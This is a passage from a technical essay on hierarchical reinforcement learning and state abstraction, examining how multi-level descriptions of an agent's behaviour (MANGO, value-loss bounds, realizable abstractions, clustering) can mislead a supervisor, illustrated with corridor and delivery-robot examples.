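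An option ends when the agent leaves its current block. The option then receives a reward of 1 − 2d, where d measures how much the actual move differs from the intended one, so a perfect match earns 1. Because this rule for ending is fixed, the agent can't learn to stop every option after a single step, as Option-Critic tends to. Each level also has a separate "task" option, trained on the game's own reward, which can, for example, reach a gift inside the current block.

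Once the options in one layer work well enough, the researchers freeze them and train the layer above, which treats them as part of its environment. The first layer is therefore very important, because its errors build up in the layers above. If each single step has a 1% chance of ending in a hole, the agent crosses a block safely about 98% of the time at level 1, 96% at level 2 and 92% at level 3. A journey of 16 steps, the width of the map, succeeds about 85% of the time. An ordinary agent with the same fault would do no better over 16 steps. But at the top level the fault appears as a large move that sometimes fails, and a reader has to look at the single steps to find out why.

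Arcudi and colleagues saw this happen when the first layer hadn't learned to avoid holes and the upper layers stalled. With careful tuning, the agent often completed almost every episode, but small changes to the settings could make it fail entirely. It reached a high success rate sooner than ordinary Q-learning but took longer to level off. The paper's abstract describes "substantial improvements", which is more than this comparison supports.

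The paper doesn't state how many layers the agent had. A caption mentions level 4, where a block would cover the entire map, so the agent probably had three levels of smaller blocks and a task policy above them.

The paper also claims that MANGO makes the agent's decisions "transparent across layers". The design allows a program to record the active option at every level, but the only evidence for the claim is one picture of the top level's value estimates. The researchers did not test people's understanding or the accuracy of predictions from the options. The blocks are also arbitrary squares, so a wall of holes could run through the middle of one. "Move right one block" would then hide the detour that a person most needs to know about. The researchers list finding better blocks automatically as future work.

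### The corridor at three levels

In MANGO, errors in the agent's behaviour spread upwards. Errors in a description can build up even when the agent behaves perfectly, as in the corridor of four cells. Merging the cells into halves A and B gave the correct expected time but a false 31% chance of being late. Now we merge A and B into C, the whole corridor.

The agent spends half its time in A, from which it can't reach the goal in one step, and half in B, from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.5 at each step in the averaged chain. The chance of leaving C is therefore 0.25 per step. The expected time to reach the goal is still 1/0.25 = 4 steps, but the chance of not having reached it after four steps is (3/4)⁴, or about 0.316.

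| Description | Expected steps | Not arrived after 4 steps | Not arrived after 8 steps | Standard deviation | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| A and B, single steps | 4 | 0.313 | 0.035 | 2.0 | 0.744 |
| C, single steps | 4 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 3.5 | 0.769 |
| C, one four-step option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

The second merge seems to do almost no harm after four steps, but after eight it nearly triples the false chance that the agent is still in the corridor. A test that covered only four steps would therefore miss most of the extra error. The problem gets worse in longer corridors. If we merge 100 cells into one group, the chain gives a 13% chance that the agent is still inside after 200 steps, although the agent always leaves after exactly 100.

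The option "cross C" avoids all of this. It always takes four steps and gives the correct value if the agent starts in cell 1 and doesn't stop on the way.

Options can still cause errors if we calculate the upper level from the lower one. Suppose that the floor is wet throughout 10% of runs and dry throughout the rest, and that crossing each half of the corridor takes three steps when it is wet and two when it is dry. The whole corridor then takes six steps in 10% of runs and four in the other 90%. If we treat the two halves as independent, we instead calculate four steps 81% of the time, five steps 18% of the time and six steps 1% of the time. Both edges of the lower graph are correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the second doesn't depend on the first. Measuring the time for "cross C" directly from the runs would avoid this error.

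### From the finest grouping to the coarsest

The corridor example shows that merging states can lose information, but it doesn't show which merges are safe. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered several kinds of state abstraction by what two states must have in common to be grouped together. The table starts with the finest.

| Kind of abstraction | Two states can share a group only if |
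|---|---|
| None | They are the same state |
| Model-irrelevance | Each action gives the same expected reward and the same chance of moving to each group |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Each action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| Q*-irrelevance | Each action has the same value in both if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| a*-irrelevance | The same action is best in both and has the same value |
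| π*-irrelevance | The same action is best in both |

The policies in the third row must treat grouped states alike. A grouping that meets one condition also meets every condition below it in the table, so the groups can get larger further down.

In the corridor, every cell has a different value, so only the last condition, which requires only that two states have the same best action, allows any merging. It allows A, B and C. Even the simplest useful description of the corridor is therefore at the coarsest end of the ordering.

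The delivery robot from the discussion of abstract policy graphs shows what distinctions the finer conditions preserve. At the start of the passage, every action has the same optimal value whichever room the parcel is for, so Q*-irrelevance allows us to merge the two starting states. Qπ-irrelevance keeps them separate, because a policy of always turning left would be good for one parcel and bad for the other.

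The finer conditions can also be stricter than an explanation needs. Model-irrelevance separates two states even if they differ only in the effect of an action that the agent never takes. To explain one trained agent, we would do better to group two states if the agent acts the same way in both and its own actions lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. This condition is close to the ideal that Topin and Veloso described before they replaced it with the value function. It isn't in the table, which concerns learning and planning well.

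### How much value a hierarchy loses

Abel asks how much reward an agent gives up if it can act only through a hierarchy. Each level has groups of states and options that start in one group and end when the agent leaves it. The value loss of a hierarchy H with n levels is

L(H) = min over π of max over s of [V*(s) − V^π(s)]

Here V* is the best possible value, and π is any policy that the top level can represent, translated into single actions. We measure the loss of the best such policy in the state where it does worst.

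Abel proves that L(H) ≤ n(κ + ℓ) if translating a policy from one level to the level below changes its value by at most κ, and if each new level can represent a policy within ℓ of the best one at the previous level. For two levels, the proof adds up the possible losses. Moving to the first level loses at most ℓ, and measuring the value there instead of in the original environment adds an error of at most κ. The second level can add the same amounts again, so the total loss is at most 2(κ + ℓ).

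The limit on the loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of levels. If κ is 0.01, ℓ is 0.02 and the greatest possible value is 1, the loss is at most 0.09 with three levels and 0.3 with ten. With 34 levels the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer rules anything out. Since κ and ℓ must cover the worst level, one bad level raises the limit for the whole hierarchy.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the formula allows. In the Frozen Lake example with a 1% fault, suppose reaching the gift is worth 1, there is no discounting and the longest journey takes 16 steps. The first layer then loses about 0.15. If the upper layers choose perfectly among their options, they lose nothing more, so the total stays at about 0.15, while the formula allows about 0.45 for three levels.

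Abel thinks both assumptions are likely to hold with the right groups and options, and suggests that algorithms could search for hierarchies that satisfy them. He also proves that a hierarchy's loss can be at most η only if every state has an option that loses no more than η when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

His experiment in Four Rooms shows how much the options matter. Each room was one abstract state. With one well-chosen option per room, all four learning algorithms found a nearly optimal policy, even after little practice. With randomly chosen options, learning failed even after a million interactions. Both cases grouped the states in the same way, so a sensible-looking grouping doesn't show whether the abstract level is any good.

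### When the level below can carry out a plan

In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) study when the lower of two levels can do what the upper one describes. An upper-level model may show that the agent can go from one group of states to another quickly and reliably. This behavior is realizable if an option achieves it from every state where the agent might enter the first group.

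The definition compares two quantities. The first, h, is the discounted chance of leaving for a particular group g′, which is lower if leaving takes longer. The second, V, is the discounted reward collected before leaving. For every entry state s, some option must satisfy

h_upper(g′) − h_lower(g′ | s) ≤ β, for every other group g′

(1 − γ)(V_upper − V_lower(s)) ≤ α

If α and β are both 0, the lower level can do everything that the upper model shows, or better.

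In one of their examples, γ is 0.95 and a group has two entrances from the same neighbouring group. The exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from the other. The best discounted chances of leaving are therefore 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, and 0.95²¹, or about 0.34. An upper model that gives 0.6 is within a tolerance of 0.09 for the first entrance but not for the second. If both entrances were close together, one figure could serve for both. (The formal definition also multiplies h by 1 − γ, which the example leaves out.)

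Their upper model tracks the previous group as well as the current one. This helps when agents from different neighbouring groups use different entrances. It doesn't help here, because both entrances connect to the same neighbouring group. The corridor has a similar problem if the agent can start in cell 2.

Realizability alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An upper model that showed no transitions and no rewards would satisfy both inequalities, because any option does at least as well as nothing. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the upper model to be optimistic. For every option the agent could use, the model must include an action that looks at least as good from every entry state. With both conditions, following the best upper-level plan loses at most

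[α(1 − γ̄) + βm] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)]

where m is the number of groups and γ̄ is the discount factor at the upper level. This is a very cautious limit. Suppose γ is 0.95, γ̄ is 0.9, there are three groups, and α is 0. The highest possible value is 20. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the upper model could overstate each discounted chance by only about 0.17 percentage points.

The paper also shows that one upper-level step can stand for several lower-level ones, provided that the agent stays in every group for some time and rewards are rare. In the corridor, crossing each half takes two steps, so the upper discount factor can be 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent could enter A at cell 2 and leave after one step, the factor would have to stay at 0.9, even if most visits lasted longer.

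To add a third level by applying the test again, we would first have to treat each pair of previous and current groups as a state, because the definition starts from an ordinary decision process at the lower level and the upper model depends on two groups at once. This could turn 10 groups into 90 pairs. Someone also has to supply the groups. The paper's learning algorithm can correct the upper model's rewards, but it can't change which states are grouped together.

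### Good behaviour is not the agent's behaviour

These guarantees concern what an agent could achieve through a hierarchy, but an explanation has to describe what a particular agent does. Even a hierarchy that meets the guarantees perfectly can be misleading about that agent's behavior.

In Abel's grid with the blocked cell, two routes to the reward are equally short, but one passes beside the penalty. Suppose the top level has a single option that takes the safer route. Its value loss from the start is 0, because no policy does better. If the trained agent takes the route beside the penalty, the explanation is wrong about which route the agent takes, and a supervisor would want to know that. Measuring the loss against the trained agent's own value instead of the best possible value wouldn't help, because the two routes have the same value.

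In the corridor, the agent can only step right, so every policy at every level is optimal and the value loss is 0 for A, B and C. Yet both averaged chains wrongly predict that the agent will be late almost a third of the time.

Realizability comes closer to description because it compares where the agent goes and how soon, but this error hardly affects it. With γ at 0.9, the averaged chain gives a discounted chance of 0.818 of moving from A to B, and the correct figure is 0.81. Discounting combines whether and when the agent leaves into one number, so early and late departures largely cancel out. The inequalities also limit only how much the upper model can overstate what the agent can do, so they still hold if the agent leaves more often or sooner than the model shows. And they require only that a suitable option exists, not that the agent uses it.

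Similar problems arise when an agent learns its own options. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier method, HIQL, learns options from a value function, so two situations with the same value can share an option even if they need completely different actions. Their method learns options from the value of each action separately. They prove that if these values are exact, two targets share an option in a given state only if the same actions are best for both. In simulated movement and object-handling tasks, their method had some success where every other method they tested failed completely.

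This condition is stronger than equal value, and it would separate more of the cases that matter to a reader. But it still concerns the best actions. If a trained agent makes a mistake on the way to one target but not the other, Wibault and colleagues' condition allows the two targets to share an option, and an explanation using that option would not show the difference.

A guarantee for explanations would have to compare the upper model with the agent's own policy. Suppose that at every upper-level decision, whatever happened before, the model's probability for any event involving the next group and the time taken is within δ of the true one. Then the model's probability for any event over the next m decisions is wrong by at most mδ. The proof adds up the errors, much as Abel's proof does.

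The result also gives a reason to use higher levels. If a run has 40 decisions at a lower level and δ is 0.01, the errors can add up to as much as 0.4. If the same run has five decisions at a higher level, they add up to at most 0.15, even if δ is 0.03. The higher level can be more reliable over a long run if each of its options has been measured well enough to keep δ small. For the averaged chain over A and B, δ is at least 0.5, because the chain gives an even chance of leaving A after one step, but an agent that has just entered A never leaves that soon.

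### More clusters are not a more detailed level

To compare two levels, a reader must be able to match their groups. Many methods let users change the number of groups but don't make the groups fit together. Patil and colleagues, whose method groups states that occur close together in time, have an elegant way to do this. They represent each state as a list of numbers, ξ, and repeatedly apply

ξ ← U softmax(β Uᵀξ)

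The columns of U are the stored states. Each update replaces ξ with a weighted average of them, in which states more similar to ξ have more weight. States that end up at the same point form a group. If β (a different quantity from the tolerance above) is 0, all the weights are equal and there is only one group. If β is very large, each stored state can keep its own point. Values in between produce an intermediate number of groups.

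A second network can learn a separate β for each state. In a test environment made of pictures from ten classes, this produced one group per class, while a fixed β left many more groups than necessary. Plans made with the resulting groups reached between 86% and 92% of randomly chosen goals in three environments. These tests show that the groups are useful for planning, but not that the groups at one value of β are subdivisions of those at another. Changing β can move the border between two groups, so a state near the border may switch groups.

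This can happen even when a method finds the best possible groups. Suppose a delivery robot has a charging bay at 0 metres, a doorway at 4, a hall at 6 and some stairs at 10. K-means produces these groups:

| Number of groups | Best groups | Total squared distance from the centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bay and doorway; hall and stairs | 16 |
| 3 | Bay; doorway and hall; stairs | 2 |

The middle of the three groups combines the doorway from one of the two original groups with the hall from the other, so the three groups don't nest inside the two. If we required nesting, we would have to split one of the original groups, and the total would be 8 instead of 2. Nested levels, like those that CLTree produces in CAPS, can therefore fit the data less well than unnested levels with the same number of groups.

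The benefit is that their explanations can be reconciled. Suppose the robot always waits in the bay and always keeps moving elsewhere, and that 100 observations find it in the bay 70 times, in the doorway 10, in the hall 15 and on the stairs 5. With two groups, the first contains the bay and the doorway, and the robot waits in 70 of its 80 observations. With three groups, the middle one contains the doorway and the hall, and the robot keeps moving in all 25 of its observations. A supervisor who sees the robot in the doorway would learn from the first description that it will probably wait and from the second that it will certainly move on.

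Nested levels can also give different answers for the doorway. If the first group splits into the bay and the doorway, the finer level shows that the robot always moves on from the doorway. But the supervisor can reconcile the two answers, because the finer level's 70 observations of waiting and 10 of moving add up to the coarser level's 70 out of 80. With the other three groups, the middle one also includes the hall, so the supervisor can't add up the figures this way or tell whether the levels disagree because one has less detail or because one is wrong.

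### An agent that has no levels

Most agents that people want to explain have a single policy that chooses one action at a time. None of the methods above supplies levels for such an agent. The Abstract Hidden Markov Model needs a list of policies, MANGO trains a new agent on squares that people chose, and the algorithm for realizable abstractions needs the groups in advance. Abel's theorem assumes suitable algorithms for making groups and options already exist.

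One could start with a tree of nested groups built from the agent's recorded states and then check each level against the one below:

1. Record new runs that played no part in building the levels.
2. For each group at the upper level, note where the agent enters, which group it goes to next and how long this takes.
3. Predict the same results by running the lower-level graph from each entry point.
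4. Compare the two sets of results separately for each entry point, with the full spread of times as well as the average.

If two levels disagree, comparing them with the agent's runs shows which is wrong. When the lower-level graph predicts that crossing the corridor sometimes takes five steps but it never does in the runs, the graph is missing something that carries over from one half to the other, such as the wet floor. When the upper level gives one duration but the runs show different durations for different entrances, either the group needs to be split or the model needs to record which entrance the agent used. The lowest level has to pass the same test against the agent's actual steps, because two levels can agree and both be wrong.

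The check needs enough runs through every entrance, including the rare ones that a small sample can miss. In a simulator, one can start extra runs at those entrances, but for a robot already at work this may be impractical or dangerous.

The check also can't be used to choose the levels, because it only rejects bad ones. Many different trees could pass, including one made of arbitrary squares like MANGO's. One could pick the tree that predicts long runs with the fewest groups, but its groups might still have no names that a supervisor would recognise. Choosing levels that are both accurate and recognisable would require a measure of how well people understand them, but the studies of adjustable graphs tested readers on one level at a time.
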